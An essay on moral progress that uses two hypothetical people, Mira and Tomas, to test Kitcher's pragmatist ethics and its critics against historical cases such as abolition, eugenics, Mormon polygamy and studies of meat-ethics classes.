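
When Tomas asks what gives Mira a duty to strangers, he seems to be asking for a moral fact that existed before anyone recognised it. The pragmatist Philip Kitcher doesn't think there are such facts. In *The Ethical Project* (2011), he argues that morality is a social technology. If he is right, we might be able to tell whether Mira has grown without first discovering what she owes a hungry stranger.

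### Kitcher's account

Kitcher begins with our distant ancestors, who lived in small bands. They cared about one another enough to live together but not enough to stop quarrelling. Someone would keep all the meat or start a fight, and the band would spend hours making peace. Kitcher calls such lapses altruism failures, in which someone fails to respond to what another person wants or feels. At least 50,000 years ago, and perhaps much earlier, people began to discuss these failures and agree on rules against them. He thinks this is how morality started, though he presents some of the steps only as ways it could have happened.

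Kitcher (2012), in *Afterthoughts. Reply to Comments*, explains that altruism can vary in how much weight people give others' wishes, how many individuals they respond to, and in how many situations they do so. Mira has come to respond to more people, while Tomas responds to fewer but gives their wishes far more weight than he used to give anyone's. We can't tell from the idea of altruism alone which pattern is better, and Kitcher thinks people had to work that out by negotiating.

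Solving one problem usually creates others. Rules about sharing let groups grow, for example, and larger groups developed ranks and masters. This is why Kitcher speaks of progress from problems rather than towards a goal. He then defines moral truth in terms of progress. A moral claim is true if people would adopt it in a progressive change and keep it through every later one. His best example is the rough principle that honesty is good and lying is bad. People will need information from one another for as long as they live together, so they will always have a reason to keep the principle.

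Kitcher believes that most past progress was partly luck, because it came when excluded people grew too loud to ignore. *Prospects for pure procedural moral progress* (2023) sets out the method he has since proposed for making progress more reliable. The method is the ideal conversation described earlier, in which the informed and sympathetic participants must also treat one another as equals. Somebody who wants relief from a situation raises it, and the others decide whether it is urgent. They then try out proposals until they find one that everybody affected would endorse. A change counts as progress if participants in later conversations of the same kind would keep endorsing it.

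### Mira and Tomas in the conversation

Nobody could hold this conversation with everyone affected, so Kitcher suggests that a person thinking alone should try to work out how it would go.

In Mira's case, a famine survivor might say that people in Mira's community had food to spare and never considered sharing it. The others would surely think this urgent. Mira's elders, also present, could say that they depend on her visits. Everyone could probably accept her sending some money abroad while still looking after her neighbours. Her wider concern would then count as progress, but her quarrel with her family might not.

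If Tomas raised his loneliness, everyone would sympathise and would probably welcome the study circle as a solution. But the survivor would ask why the solution had to include giving up on her, and Tomas would have to answer while sympathising with her and knowing exactly what his donations used to buy. So everyone in the conversation would probably approve of his friendships and reject his indifference.

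These verdicts depend on what we imagine the participants saying. Tomas could imagine a survivor telling him she would never ask a man to neglect his friends. He would do better to find out what actual survivors say, even though they are not fully informed or especially sympathetic to him.

### Who says what morality is for?

Tomas could also deny that morality exists to make people more responsive to one another. Allen Buchanan's *The open-ended normativity of the ethical* (2012) finds two functions in Kitcher's account: in some places, to remedy altruism failures because they cause trouble for the group, and in others, to remedy them whether or not they do. The difference matters for the people Tomas used to help, since they live thousands of miles away and can't cause the circle any trouble.

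Kitcher answers by comparing quarrels to the pain that leads someone to a doctor, and limited altruism to the infection that causes the pain. Limited altruism caused trouble so often, and in so many activities, that treating each quarrel separately would never have worked. Early bands also had to consider every member, because the members all needed one another. Kitcher denies that he has hidden a moral assumption in the word "problem". Almost any human being would find life in such a fragile group frustrating, whatever else they wanted, and we can establish this by ordinary observation.

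That explains why members of a band had to respond to one another, but not why they should have responded to outsiders who could neither help nor harm them. Kitcher replies that people's actions now affect others all over the world, so the same problem arises globally and everyone belongs in the conversation. But the dependence is often one-sided. A drought relief fund may need Tomas's money even though he needs nothing from the people it feeds.

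Morality has also acquired other functions, such as making richer forms of life possible, and these can conflict with the original one. Tomas might say that deep friendship now matters more than wide responsiveness. Kitcher denies that any expert can settle such conflicts. Philosophers may propose how to weigh the functions, but the people affected have to decide together. But he argues that giving priority to the original function fits better with our other knowledge and commitments than abandoning it.

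*Reconstruction in Moral Philosophy?* (Braddock and Rosenberg 2012) questions whether remedying altruism failures was morality's original function. Braddock and Rosenberg think people needed norms much earlier, to share childcare, teach toolmaking, and develop language. A person who spent her days improving axes had to rely on others for food, and they had to accept that she had earned it. If these norms came first, remedying altruism failures was only one of morality's early functions. Kitcher replies that 50,000 years was always a minimum, and that these kinds of cooperation typically broke down because someone failed to respond to someone else. He may be right, but if nearly every failure to cooperate is an altruism failure, the theory is less useful for judging which failures matter most.

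### Why is a solved problem morally better?

Braddock and Rosenberg point out that even if Kitcher is right about the original function of ethics, we can still sensibly ask whether remedying altruism failures is morally good. For example, a gang that settles its quarrels has solved a problem, but it may now rob people more efficiently.

They also worry about what happens when circumstances change. Imagine that cheap energy ends all scarcity, so that failing to help someone hardly matters. Moral rules would then serve no purpose, and on Kitcher's account they might lapse, though most people think cruelty would still be wrong. Or imagine scarcity so extreme that two people have only enough food for one, and both will die if they share it equally. Norms might therefore change with the environment and never form a lasting set, and Kitcher defines moral truth as whatever lasts.

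Kitcher accepts that his account depends on the conditions of human life. In his view, honesty will remain good as long as people live together and need information, and there would be no ethics for completely self-sufficient angels. He admits that some familiar moral maxims might turn out not to be true in his sense. The case of scarcity seems less damaging than the case of abundance. Two starving people who see that sharing would kill them both might agree to draw lots, and the rule of sharing they gave up would have been a poor statement of what they cared about.

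O'Connor and other commentators accuse Kitcher of trying to derive what people ought to do from facts about what they have done, a step David Hume warned against. Kitcher answers that people never start from facts alone. They always have some moral commitments already, and the question is how to revise them when they learn something new. He compares this with eighteenth-century chemists giving up the theory that burning releases a substance called phlogiston. Logic alone did not settle the choice, and the chemists had to judge which problems were urgent and which explanations were promising. Kitcher's account is a fair description of how Mira changed, but it offers little to someone like the coherent Caligula, who starts with no commitment that concern for others could grow from.

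### Does realism explain the success?

In *The Moral Realism of Pragmatic Naturalism*, Rottschaefer (2012) accepts most of Kitcher's history but thinks that moral facts explain why moral practices succeed. He imagines a small girl, Sonia, who hits her baby brother. Her mother could threaten her, withdraw affection, or point out that her brother is crying because it hurts. Research on parenting suggests that the last method is best for giving children a lasting conscience. Rottschaefer concludes that the harm itself helps to produce Sonia's moral belief. He suggests that situations contain "moral affordances", opportunities to bring about something good for beings like us, and that we detect them through emotions such as compassion. He adds that a moral code doesn't work just because people believe it does.

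Kitcher replies that Sonia would learn her community's rules in this way whether or not the rules were correct. A mother in Mira's old community could use the same method to teach a child to pity her cousins and nobody else. The method doesn't explain how anyone first detected a moral fact that the whole community had missed. The Quaker John Woolman, who campaigned against slavery in the eighteenth century, may have felt the suffering of slaves keenly, but his feeling "does not come with its progressive moral character clearly labeled". He still had to answer the arguments of pious neighbours who thought that this suffering didn't matter. Rottschaefer agrees that emotions provide only fallible evidence, which people have to discuss. He and Kitcher would therefore give Woolman much the same advice, though they disagree about what makes it good.

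### Do the conditions already contain the answer?

Anyone who enters Kitcher's conversation must sympathise with all the others and treat them as equals. These requirements are close to Mira's new values. Tomas could complain that he can't take part without first giving up the view he wants to defend.

The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas has a similar theory and a bolder answer to this complaint. He holds that a norm is valid only if everyone it affects could freely accept the consequences of everybody following it. He thinks people who argue sincerely have already committed themselves to something like this, because trying to convince someone by argument assumes that reasons should decide the matter and that silencing people who disagree would spoil the result. On this view, Tomas would contradict himself if he argued that some people's objections don't count, since by arguing he assumes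 that everyone's do. But he could assume only that the objections of whoever is arguing with him count, and still deny that he owes a hearing to people he will never meet, or he could stop arguing altogether.

Kitcher makes no such claim about argument itself. According to *Prospects for pure procedural moral progress*, he thinks people learned the conditions for an ideal conversation from experience and may go on revising them. He looks for what clear cases of progress have in common, such as the movements against slavery and for the rights of women and of gay people. In each, people who had been ignored got others to listen to them. He models the ideal conversation on what went well in these cases, with the flaws removed.

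We have to use our present values to choose those cases, so someone who thought they were disasters would learn a different method from history. Kitcher can accept this, since he never promised to start from nothing. His approach may even work on Tomas, who presumably agrees that abolishing slavery was progress. We could ask him why. If he says that slaves had a claim to be heard by people who profited from ignoring them, he has accepted a reason that isn't obviously limited to people in his circle. He might reply that profiting from someone's suffering is different from failing to relieve it. That would be a real disagreement about what to learn from abolition, and the conversation's conditions wouldn't settle it.

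### When the procedure makes the progress

*Prospects for pure procedural moral progress* uses Rawls's distinction between kinds of procedural justice to separate the ways a good conversation could be related to progress. If one child cuts a cake and the other chooses first, they will reliably get equal slices, which we can check by weighing them. Rawls calls this perfect procedural justice. A criminal trial is imperfect, because it usually convicts the right person but sometimes fails. In both cases, we know what a good result is without mentioning the procedure. In a fair lottery, which is an example of pure procedural justice, there is no fact about who ought to win until someone draws the ticket, so whoever wins fairly is the rightful winner.

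When the participants in Kitcher's conversation agree that a change is progress, their agreement could be evidence that it is, as a trial verdict is evidence of guilt, and they could still be wrong. Alternatively, their agreement could be what makes the change progress, as a lottery draw makes someone the winner. The 2023 paper reads Kitcher in the second way and finds two difficulties.

One problem concerns people who accept an unfair situation. Suppose that only men may speak at meetings in Mira's old community, and that all the women think this is proper. Nobody complains, so the conversation never begins. If the women accept the rule because of a factual mistake, such as a belief that women can't follow long arguments, full information will help. But they might know all the facts and still not mind. Kitcher says that societies should re-examine such restrictions from time to time even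 if nobody complains. The paper argues that a pure proceduralist can't explain why. Even if the women's acceptance came from a bad process, they might not withdraw it in a better one. And if we say that women ought to be free to speak regardless of what anyone thinks, we have appealed to a standard outside the procedure.

The paper suggests that pure proceduralists should accept that people do nothing wrong by failing to make progress when nobody objects. This is a serious drawback, because a community could then avoid every obligation to improve by raising people who never objected. Chickens don't object in words either, so any obligation to treat them better would depend on whether somebody happened to speak for them.

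The other difficulty is explaining why the result matters. Abolishing slavery mattered enormously, while alphabetizing someone's books doesn't, even if everyone affected endorses it. A pure proceduralist can say that the conversation serves a deep human need to live together and carry out our own plans. But then morality seems to be only a useful means to those plans, which isn't how people usually think of it when they help someone. A realist who makes this complaint can at least point to something else that makes progress important.

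The paper ends by suggesting that morality may be a joint project that creates facts. Money and marriages exist because people take part in the practices that sustain them, yet it is a fact that a particular couple is married. Perhaps people can create moral facts in a similar way, which would explain how progress could be real without being a discovery. But this also means that Tomas's circle might create moral facts for its members, unless some further rule gives outsiders a place in the project.

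### Learning, and kinds of progress

The German philosopher Rahel Jaeggi also thinks progress lies in how a society changes. In *Précis*, a summary of her book *Progress and Regression*, Jaeggi (2025) describes progress as learning from crises without a goal fixed in advance. Pinkard (2025), in *Forms of Life*, notes that Jaeggi accepts Kitcher's distinction between progress from something and progress towards something. She pays particular attention to second-order problems, which arise when a society's ways of solving problems stop working. A failed harvest is a first-order problem. If officials punish anyone who reports a failed harvest, the society also has a second-order problem, and it will probably go hungry again. Regression, in her sense, happens when something blocks or reverses this kind of learning.

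This fits what seems worrying about the circle. If the members had made Tomas ashamed to mention outsiders, they would have damaged his ability to notice mistakes, and we could say so without deciding what he owes to strangers. If they had welcomed every objection, we would have much less to criticise on Jaeggi's account.

But people can also learn to do terrible things. A secret police force might study its failures, encourage its officers to report mistakes, and become very good at catching dissidents. Jaeggi could answer that a society that silences dissidents learns less as a whole. This is often true, but it seems an odd explanation of why torturing them is wrong. Moral progress also doesn't always require learning. When a country lets gay couples marry, it extends a familiar institution to people it had excluded, and the change would be good even if a court had imposed it on a public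 that had learned nothing.

In *Processual Progress, the Deflation of History, and the De-substantiation of Problems*, Wagner (2025) isn't persuaded by Jaeggi's slogan that societies solve problems rather than have goals. People often disagree about what the problem is. Mira's elders thought the problem was young people leaving, while Mira thought it was that nobody cared about the next valley. In *Norm Smuggling*, Ebner-Landy reports that for Jaeggi a successful form of life finds "the appropriate solution" to its problem. It is hard to say which solution is appropriate without some view of what people need or deserve.

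Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell make less effort to avoid such views. In *The Evolution of Moral Progress* (2018), they argue that progress takes many forms, so no single function could account for all of it. Besides the forms mentioned at the start, they list better motives, better moral reasoning, and a better understanding of justice and the virtues. Two more concern which things people treat as moral matters. In proper moralisation, people come to see that something they thought harmless is wrong, as many did with sexual harassment. In proper demoralisation, they stop condemning something that was never wrong, such as lending money at interest.

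The list helps us describe Mira and Tomas more exactly. Mira would say that she better understands who matters. Tomas would say that he has gone through proper demoralisation, because he has stopped condemning himself for something innocent. Both are recognised kinds of progress. But Tomas's claim depends on what counts as "proper", and Buchanan and Powell openly rely on a broadly liberal morality to decide that. *Reply to Comments* (Buchanan and Powell, 2019) reports that some critics think a theory of progress has to presuppose a moral theory, and that others doubt whether greater inclusion is progress at all.

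The philosopher Hanno Sauer thinks we can make such moral judgements without believing in independent moral facts. In a 2019 paper, he argues against realism from how much people agree about morality, for instance about helping relatives and returning favours, whereas other opponents of realism usually point to disagreement. He argues that if moral facts were independent of us, we should expect that they would be hard to discover and that people would have disagreed about them widely, as they did about the stars for most of history. The agreement makes more sense if these values come from needs that all human groups share.

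In *Moral Teleology* (2023), Sauer also rejects treating past and present values as simply two equal sides of a dispute. Later views often grew out of earlier ones through argument and struggle, and people who have lived both with and without an institution such as slavery rarely want it back. There are exceptions. Napoleon restored slavery in French colonies in 1802, eight years after France had abolished it, although the people he re-enslaved hadn't asked for this. The comparison supports abolition only if we count their preferences as well as the planters', which is a moral judgement. Sauer can accept that, and he then needs only our values and the facts about what changed to call abolition progress. His argument shows that judgements of progress don't require realism, but it gives us no new way to settle this one, because Tomas can argue the same way from his own values.

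### Building the standard from practical reason

Constructivists also hold that a procedure makes moral claims correct, but it can be one that a single person carries out. This is an advantage over Kitcher's account, because a woman can then reason that her silence at meetings is unjust even if nobody has complained.

Christine Korsgaard, following Kant, argues that anyone who values anything has to value their own humanity, because their ends matter only as the ends of someone who can choose. She thinks consistency requires them to value humanity in everyone else too. If she is right, Tomas can't devote himself to his friends without implicitly accepting that strangers matter, and he has become worse by his own standards. T. M. Scanlon proposes a different test. He holds that an act is wrong if every principle allowing it is one that somebody could reasonably reject. A starving stranger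 could reasonably reject a principle that lets Tomas ignore her whenever he prefers his friends' company. It would be harder for her to reasonably reject one that lets him spend most of his time with his friends.

Tomas will resist a step in each argument. He can say that his humanity matters to him because it is his, and that a stranger's matters to the stranger. He can also ask what makes a rejection reasonable. If it is reasonable because ignoring her would be wrong, Scanlon's test is circular. If it is reasonable because she loses so much more than Tomas would, comparing their losses already treats them as equals. Braddock and Rosenberg point out, in favour of accounts like Korsgaard's, that they would endorse roughly the same norms however the environment changed. Kitcher thinks such accounts can't explain the authority of those norms any better than he can.

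### Improving a sensibility

Kitcher also challenges philosophers who think moral judgements express attitudes to explain what makes later emotions better than earlier ones. He says he can't find an explanation in any of their writings. Simon Blackburn's account of error is at least the beginning of one. Blackburn thinks each of us has a moral sensibility, a settled way of responding to what we notice, and that we can admire or deplore sensibilities as we do anything else. We admire people who are observant and imaginative, for example, and distrust those who are callous or easily flattered. So I can see that my own sensibility could be better, and worry, as described earlier, that one of my views wouldn't survive the improvement.

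On this account, the younger Mira was mistaken to be indifferent if becoming more imaginative would have ended her indifference, and she grew if that is what ended it. To judge this, she needs only to regard imagination as an improvement, without any moral fact to compare herself with.

Andy Egan argued in 2007 that this account makes some of a person's own views immune from error. Call a moral belief stable if its holder would keep it through every change they would count as an improvement. Mira might have a stable belief about cruelty, for example. If a mistaken belief is one that improvement would remove, then none of her stable beliefs can be mistaken, and she can know this without examining any of them. But she can call Tomas's stable beliefs mistaken, because she judges them by what she counts as an improvement, and a belief he would keep through all of his improvements might be removed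 by hers. Egan called this asymmetry smug, and it also arises when Tomas judges Mira.

One reply is that nobody knows which of their beliefs are stable. Mira has been sure of things before and changed her mind, so she has good reason to stay humble. This answers a practical worry, but Egan's objection stands even if she never learns which of her beliefs are stable, because it seems possible for anyone, including oneself, to be wrong in a way that can't be corrected.

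Blackburn replies that Egan misunderstands his project. Blackburn is explaining what people are doing when they worry about being wrong, and he doesn't claim that error consists in a belief's failure to survive improvement. If Mira announced that all her stable beliefs were true, she would be making a rather conceited moral claim, which a person of good sensibility probably wouldn't make. Other expressivists have found this reply incomplete because it doesn't explain what someone is worried about when they think "even my most stable belief might be wrong."

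Mira could instead worry about her idea of improvement. She now counts wide reading and vivid imagination as improvements, but she once counted obedience to her elders as one. Perhaps she will come to value something she can't yet appreciate, and a belief that looks stable by her present standards won't survive the later ones. This possibility captures much of what people mean when they say they might be deeply wrong. Egan could redefine stability to include every change of standards she would accept, and the problem would return for beliefs that survive all those changes. The expressivist can then follow Gamester and say that it may be indeterminate who is right, or accept that a small asymmetry remains.

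The asymmetry matters less for someone whose sensibility could obviously still improve. Mira may never have heard her parents describe the two years when she stopped visiting, and Tomas may not have spoken to anyone who received his money. Each would probably agree that a person who had listened to these people would be a better judge. They could start by listening to them, without first answering Egan's question about a perfectly improved sensibility.

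## What do historical changes in moral belief show?

Historical evidence can help show whether people's values change when they listen to those harmed by them. We also know how some historical changes turned out, which Mira and Tomas can't yet know about their own. Nearly everyone now thinks that turning against slavery was an improvement and that embracing eugenics was a mistake. If the good changes came about differently from the bad ones, the difference might help us judge new cases. So we have reason to ask what caused each change, whom people listened to, who gained, and whether critics could still object.

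### The Quakers give up their slaves

Around 1742, a shopkeeper in New Jersey sold a Black woman and told his clerk, John Woolman, to write the bill of sale. Woolman wrote it, but felt so uneasy that he told his employer and the buyer, both Quakers like himself, that he thought keeping slaves was inconsistent with Christianity. The next time someone asked him to write such a document, he refused. He spent much of his life visiting Quaker slaveholders in their homes to talk quietly with them, and sometimes left money for the slaves who had waited on him.

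Other Quakers had objected to slavery earlier, with little success. At a meeting in 1738, Benjamin Lay ran a sword through a hollow book containing a bladder of red juice, which splashed the people nearby. The Quakers disowned him. But in 1758 their yearly meeting in Philadelphia stopped letting members who bought or sold slaves take part in its business, and in 1776 it decided to expel members who would not free their slaves. The Open University credits Woolman and his fellow Quakers with the first organised and principled criticism of slavery in Britain, though a few individuals had called for abolition as early as the 1570s.

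Woolman's conscience was one cause of the Quakers' turn against slavery, and war was another. When war broke out on Pennsylvania's frontier in the 1750s, many Quakers thought that God was punishing them for their worldliness, which made them more willing to hear that they should give something up. Slaveholding members lost valuable property, and they could argue against the change for years because any member could speak at a meeting. Enslaved people had no such right, and most Quakers learned what enslaved people thought only from people like Woolman.

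### Parliament, the sugar boycott and the revolts

In the late 1780s, a small group of mostly Quakers set out to persuade Parliament to end Britain's slave trade. HistPhil's *New Works in the Field* (2023) describes how pamphlets, sermons and petitions spread within a few years, while people of different religions and classes boycotted slave-grown sugar. Parliament abolished the trade in 1807 and slavery itself in 1833.

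John Newton, who wrote the hymn "Amazing Grace", had once captained a slave ship. The University of Bath's *Movements must be built from the bottom up* notes that he was deeply religious and had no moral scruples about the trade. He came to look back on it in horror only once abolitionists had begun to challenge it seriously. He left the sea in 1754 and published his attack on the trade in 1788. In the years between, he remembered the people he had chained and had plenty of time to think, but he seems to have lacked other people who treated what he remembered as a crime.

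Enslaved people also made Britain confront slavery. Olaudah Equiano's autobiography, published in 1789, gave readers a former slave's own account of slavery. Slaves in the French colony of Saint-Domingue revolted in 1791 and founded the independent state of Haiti in 1804. In Jamaica, tens of thousands revolted in December 1831, and news of the planters' brutal reprisals reached Britain shortly before Parliament voted for abolition. HistPhil credits resistance by enslaved people with helping to revive the abolition movement after a conservative backlash against the French Revolution.

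Other causes of the British antislavery movement had little to do with what anyone owed to slaves. The historian Christopher Leslie Brown, in *Making Sense of Moral Change*, traces the movement's timing to the American Revolution and its aftermath. Losing the colonies had left Britons arguing about whether their empire was virtuous, and opposing the slave trade was a way to show that it could be. Without that war, it might have been decades before many people listened to the same arguments. Self-interest explains less than one might expect, because sugar was very profitable. Even so, Parliament paid the slaveholders £20 million in compensation and gave the freed people nothing.

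### Anderson on contention and experiment

The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson thinks moral inquiry should work more like scientific inquiry. The Prindle Institute's *Learning From History with Elizabeth Anderson* (2018) explains that she wants people to try out ways of living together and to look for techniques that remove bias. She developed this view partly by asking why so many arguments against slavery failed.

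In a 2015 address, Anderson argued that the usual methods of moral philosophy did little to correct the bias of American slaveholders. When abolitionists quoted the Golden Rule, slaveholders could accept it and say that they treated their slaves as they would want to be treated if they were slaves. Asking slaveholders to imagine changing places with their slaves failed for similar reasons. Reflective equilibrium didn't clearly favour the abolitionists either, because many white abolitionists shared premises with their opponents, including racist ones and a belief in the authority of the Bible.

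Abolitionists' arguments could also backfire. To deny that Black people were naturally inferior, many eighteenth-century opponents of slavery said that slavery degraded the minds of enslaved people. According to *The Effects of Slavery on Enslaved People and Eighteenth-Century Antislavery Arguments*, people sometimes used this claim to oppose immediate abolition.

Anderson thinks that power causes this kind of bias, because people who can command others easily come to think they have a right to. She therefore gives a large role to contention, in which people with less power refuse to obey, protest or rebel. For example, when slaves keep running away, a planter who believes they are content has to explain why they leave.

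The second corrective is experiment. Anderson (2014), in *The Quest for Free Labor*, studies how Haiti, Jamaica and the United States tried systems of free labour after slavery ended. Many planters had predicted that freed people would not work without force. In Jamaica, many freed people left the plantations to farm their own plots, and sugar exports fell. Planters took this as proof that they had been right, but the freed people were working for themselves, and many thought freedom meant deciding when to work and what to grow. Anderson argues that their struggles over the terms of labour shaped how others understood freedom. In her view, experiments are more likely to correct bias when everyone affected can help design and interpret them.

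This explains well why Newton could reflect for so long without learning much. But private reasoning can sometimes correct such a bias. Anderson herself discusses William Henry Brisbane, a South Carolina slaveholder who had defended slavery. He changed his mind in the 1830s after trying to answer an abolitionist's arguments, and later bought back slaves he had sold so that he could free them. Perhaps arguments can convert a few people like Brisbane, while whole societies need more pressure. If so, the prospects are poor for chickens and people not yet born, because they can't apply that pressure themselves.

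### The learned defence of slavery

In the American South, opinion moved the other way. Thomas Jefferson owned slaves but admitted that slavery was wrong, and many Southern leaders of his generation called it a necessary evil. By 1837, Senator John C. Calhoun was calling it "a positive good". Cotton had become very profitable by then, and Nat Turner had led a slave revolt in Virginia in 1831. After the revolt, Virginia's legislature debated gradual emancipation and decided against it. Thomas Dew, a professor at the College of William and Mary, responded to the debate with a long defence of slavery. The revolt frightened many white Virginians into defending slavery, even though resistance by enslaved people had helped turn Britons against it.

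The defenders of slavery quoted Aristotle and the Bible and studied economics. George Fitzhugh argued in the 1850s that Northern employers dismissed workers who grew old or ill, while a slaveholder had to look after his slaves for life. Some of what he said about Northern factories was true. He and his allies answered their opponents' arguments and made their own position more coherent, so they seemed to be doing much of what reflective equilibrium requires.

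Abraham Lincoln noticed in the 1850s that nobody who wrote in praise of slavery ever asked to become a slave. Thousands of enslaved people risked their lives to reach the North, while Northern factory workers did not flee south to become slaves. This is roughly the evidence Mill asked for when he proposed consulting people who know both ways of life. Fitzhugh's readers could have asked the people around them who had lived in slavery, if those people had been free to answer honestly.

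Enslaved people could not safely criticize slavery, and white critics were hardly safer. Most Southern states restricted teaching slaves to read, a Charleston mob burned abolitionist mail in 1835, and the US House of Representatives refused to consider antislavery petitions from 1836 to 1844. Southern writers could read Northern critics, but a Southern professor who came to agree with them risked his job. The white people who wrote, taught and voted also belonged to the group that profited from slavery.

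### Bentham and the eugenicists

Around 1785, when England still hanged men for having sex with each other, Jeremy Bentham wrote an essay arguing that it should not be a crime. He could find nobody the act harmed, since both men consented to it and enjoyed it. He considered the usual claims that it weakened men, reduced the population or deprived women of husbands, and found the evidence for each poor. He concluded that people punished it because it disgusted them, and that disgust did not justify hanging anyone.

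Bentham was afraid to publish the essay, which first appeared in print in 1978, so it did not help the men England continued to hang for sodomy until 1835. Nobody could criticise it while he lived, and men who loved men could not safely tell him about their lives, so it had neither the contention nor the experiments that Anderson recommends. Yet most people in Britain today would say he was right, and he had nothing obvious to gain. Among these cases, the essay is the best evidence that a person working alone can reason their way past a prejudice.

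Bentham's reasoning could also go badly wrong. In the 1790s, he proposed that a private company should run hundreds of workhouses for the poor, who would have to stay until their labour had paid for their keep. He thought this would be good for nearly everyone, including the inmates, though he might have changed his mind after living as an inmate for a few years.

Many later reformers who admired science and wanted to reduce suffering supported eugenics, the attempt to improve a population by controlling who has children. In 1907 Indiana passed the first law allowing the state to sterilise people without their consent. About thirty other states followed, and American doctors sterilised more than 60,000 people under these laws. Supporters included university presidents, doctors and campaigners for the poor. They often said they were protecting future generations, and caring about people who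 don't exist yet usually counts as widening one's concern.

Critics of eugenics were able to object publicly. The writer G. K. Chesterton published a book against it in 1922, and the Catholic Church condemned compulsory sterilisation in 1930. But the people most at risk had almost no say. In 1927, the US Supreme Court let Virginia sterilise Carrie Buck, a young woman whom officials had labelled feeble-minded. Her lawyer had served on the board of the institution that wanted to sterilise her, and called no witnesses for her. The officials also claimed that her baby daughter was mentally defective, but the girl later did well at school.

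Much of the case for eugenics rested on bad biology, so some supporters could have given up eugenics without changing any of their values. Others thought a person's usefulness determined how much that person mattered, and better biology would not have corrected that view.

### Huckleberry Finn, Himmler and Edwards

A person who does not trust the principles around them might rely on their feelings. In *The Conscience of Huckleberry Finn*, Bennett (1974) compares three people whose sympathies related differently to a bad morality. He uses "sympathy" to mean any fellow-feeling, such as pity for someone who is lonely or in pain. He calls a morality bad if he deeply disapproves of its principles, and he expects his readers to disapprove of them too.

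In Mark Twain's novel, Huck is helping Jim escape from slavery, and his conscience torments him because he has learned to see slaves as property. He thinks he is robbing Jim's owner, who never did him any harm. He sets off in a canoe to turn Jim in, but feels sick when Jim calls him the best friend he ever had. When two slave-hunters ask about the man on his raft, Huck says the man is white, and despises himself for being weak. Bennett points out that Huck's reasons all favor turning Jim in, and that he has only a feeling in favor of helping him.

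Heinrich Himmler, who commanded the Nazi SS, also had a conflict between principle and sympathy, but he followed his principles. He told his generals that their glory was to have carried out mass murder and remained decent. He wanted them neither to become heartless nor to break down. He suffered from nausea and stomach convulsions, which his doctor attributed to this conflict. Bennett concludes that Himmler had kept some sympathy for his victims and took pride in overcoming it.

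The eighteenth-century theologian Jonathan Edwards seems to have felt no conflict. He taught that sinners deserve to suffer in hell forever and that the saints in heaven will rejoice at the sight. He said they will feel no pity because they will know it is not fitting. Bennett calls this morality worse than Himmler's, though Edwards tortured nobody. He suspects that Edwards felt little pity himself, because he thought it could be adjusted so easily.

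Huck's solution is to give up on morality and do whatever comes handiest. That works for him because he is kind, but Bennett thinks people need principles for the days when they feel mean or depressed. He recommends checking principles against sympathies instead. The poet Wilfred Owen, for example, went to the First World War an enthusiastic soldier, and what he saw there made him close to a pacifist. But sympathy should not always override principle. A mother may have to hand her screaming child to a doctor, and Bennett thinks it was right to go on fighting the Second World War despite the horror of particular incidents.

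He gives no rule for telling these conflicts apart, and sympathy can support either side. Huck's conscience also appeals to his pity for "poor Miss Watson", who owns Jim. The philosopher Nomy Arpaly adds that Huck may be responding to a good reason without recognising it as one, because months on a raft with Jim have shown him that Jim is a person like himself. If she is right, Huck's feeling deserves trust because of what he has learned about Jim, and we should be warier of feelings about people we have never met.

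Bennett's comparison is rather worrying for Tomas, whose pity for strangers faded as he came to think he owed them nothing. Edwards made his feelings fit his theory in much the same way. If Tomas still felt pity, he could at least check his principle against it. But his friends could say that his old pity was as misplaced as the sympathy that would keep a sick child from the doctor.

### Obedience before conviction

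The government pressure that made the Mormon Church give up polygamy lasted for decades. From 1852, church leaders publicly defended the practice as a commandment from God. Congress made it a crime in 1862, and in the 1880s federal courts convicted more than a thousand Mormons of polygamy or related offences. An 1887 law dissolved the church as a legal corporation and let the government seize most of its property. In 1890 the church's president, Wilford Woodruff, announced that he would obey the law. He later said that God had shown him what would happen otherwise, including the loss of the temples.

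Some leaders went on performing plural marriages in secret, and the church began to expel people for them only after a second declaration in 1904. Later generations grew up with monogamy and came to believe in it. In a 2011 Pew Research Center survey, 86% of American Mormons said polygamy was morally wrong. Their approval of monogamy is sincere, but force helped cause it, and Woodruff's generation gave up polygamy without being convinced it was wrong.

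The government claimed to be rescuing Mormon women, but it paid little attention to what they said. Several thousand of them met in Salt Lake City in 1870 to protest a bill to suppress polygamy. Some may have spoken under pressure from their husbands and leaders, and a few women who had left the church campaigned against polygamy. But women in Utah had been able to vote since 1870, and the 1887 law took this right away.

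Someone who thinks polygamy harms women can call the result an improvement and still object to how it came about.

### A class on eating meat

Historians can't rerun any of these changes without the war, the revolt or the court case, but experimenters can do something like this with smaller changes. In *Do ethics classes influence student behavior?*, Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2020) tested whether an ordinary philosophy class can change what students eat. Cokelet and Singer expected students to buy less meat, while Schwitzgebel expected no detectable effect, partly because ethics professors seem to behave no better than other professors.

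The study covered 1,332 students in four large courses at the University of California, Riverside. One group read an article arguing that eating meat from factory farms is wrong, discussed it for fifty minutes, and could watch a video on the subject. The other group did the same with an article on giving to charity. Enrolment assigned students to groups roughly at random in the spring, but less so in the autumn. About a week later, 43% of the meat group said that eating factory-farmed meat was unethical, compared with 29% of the charity group.

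The researchers also obtained 13,642 receipts from campus restaurants for 495 of the students. They focused on purchases of at least $4.99, to leave out most snacks. The share of these purchases that contained meat fell from 52% to 45% in the meat group and stayed at 52% in the charity group. The effect did not appear to fade over several weeks. Hardly anyone became a vegetarian, so many students must have cut down a little. A second measure, based on vouchers for a particular restaurant, found no difference between the groups. Only 10% of each group chose a meal without meat, but too few students used the vouchers to rule out a small effect.

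In the earlier study, all the teaching assistants for the meat classes were vegetarians, which might have influenced their students. Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2023), in *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics*, therefore repeated the study with 730 students and mostly non-vegetarian assistants, and showed the video to only half of the classes. Agreement that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical rose from 37% to 54%, with increases whether or not students saw the video. Among the 113 students with usable receipts, the share of larger purchases containing meat fell from 51% to 42%, while it barely changed in a comparison group of 226 students who had not taken the courses. The fall was clear among students who saw the video, but the evidence was weaker for the others.

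The pandemic prevented Schwitzgebel and colleagues from following students for as long as they had hoped. They describe another study, at Occidental College, in which students learned about meat's effects on health and the climate. The share of meals with meat fell from about 58% to 54% but had nearly returned to its old level by the end of the year.

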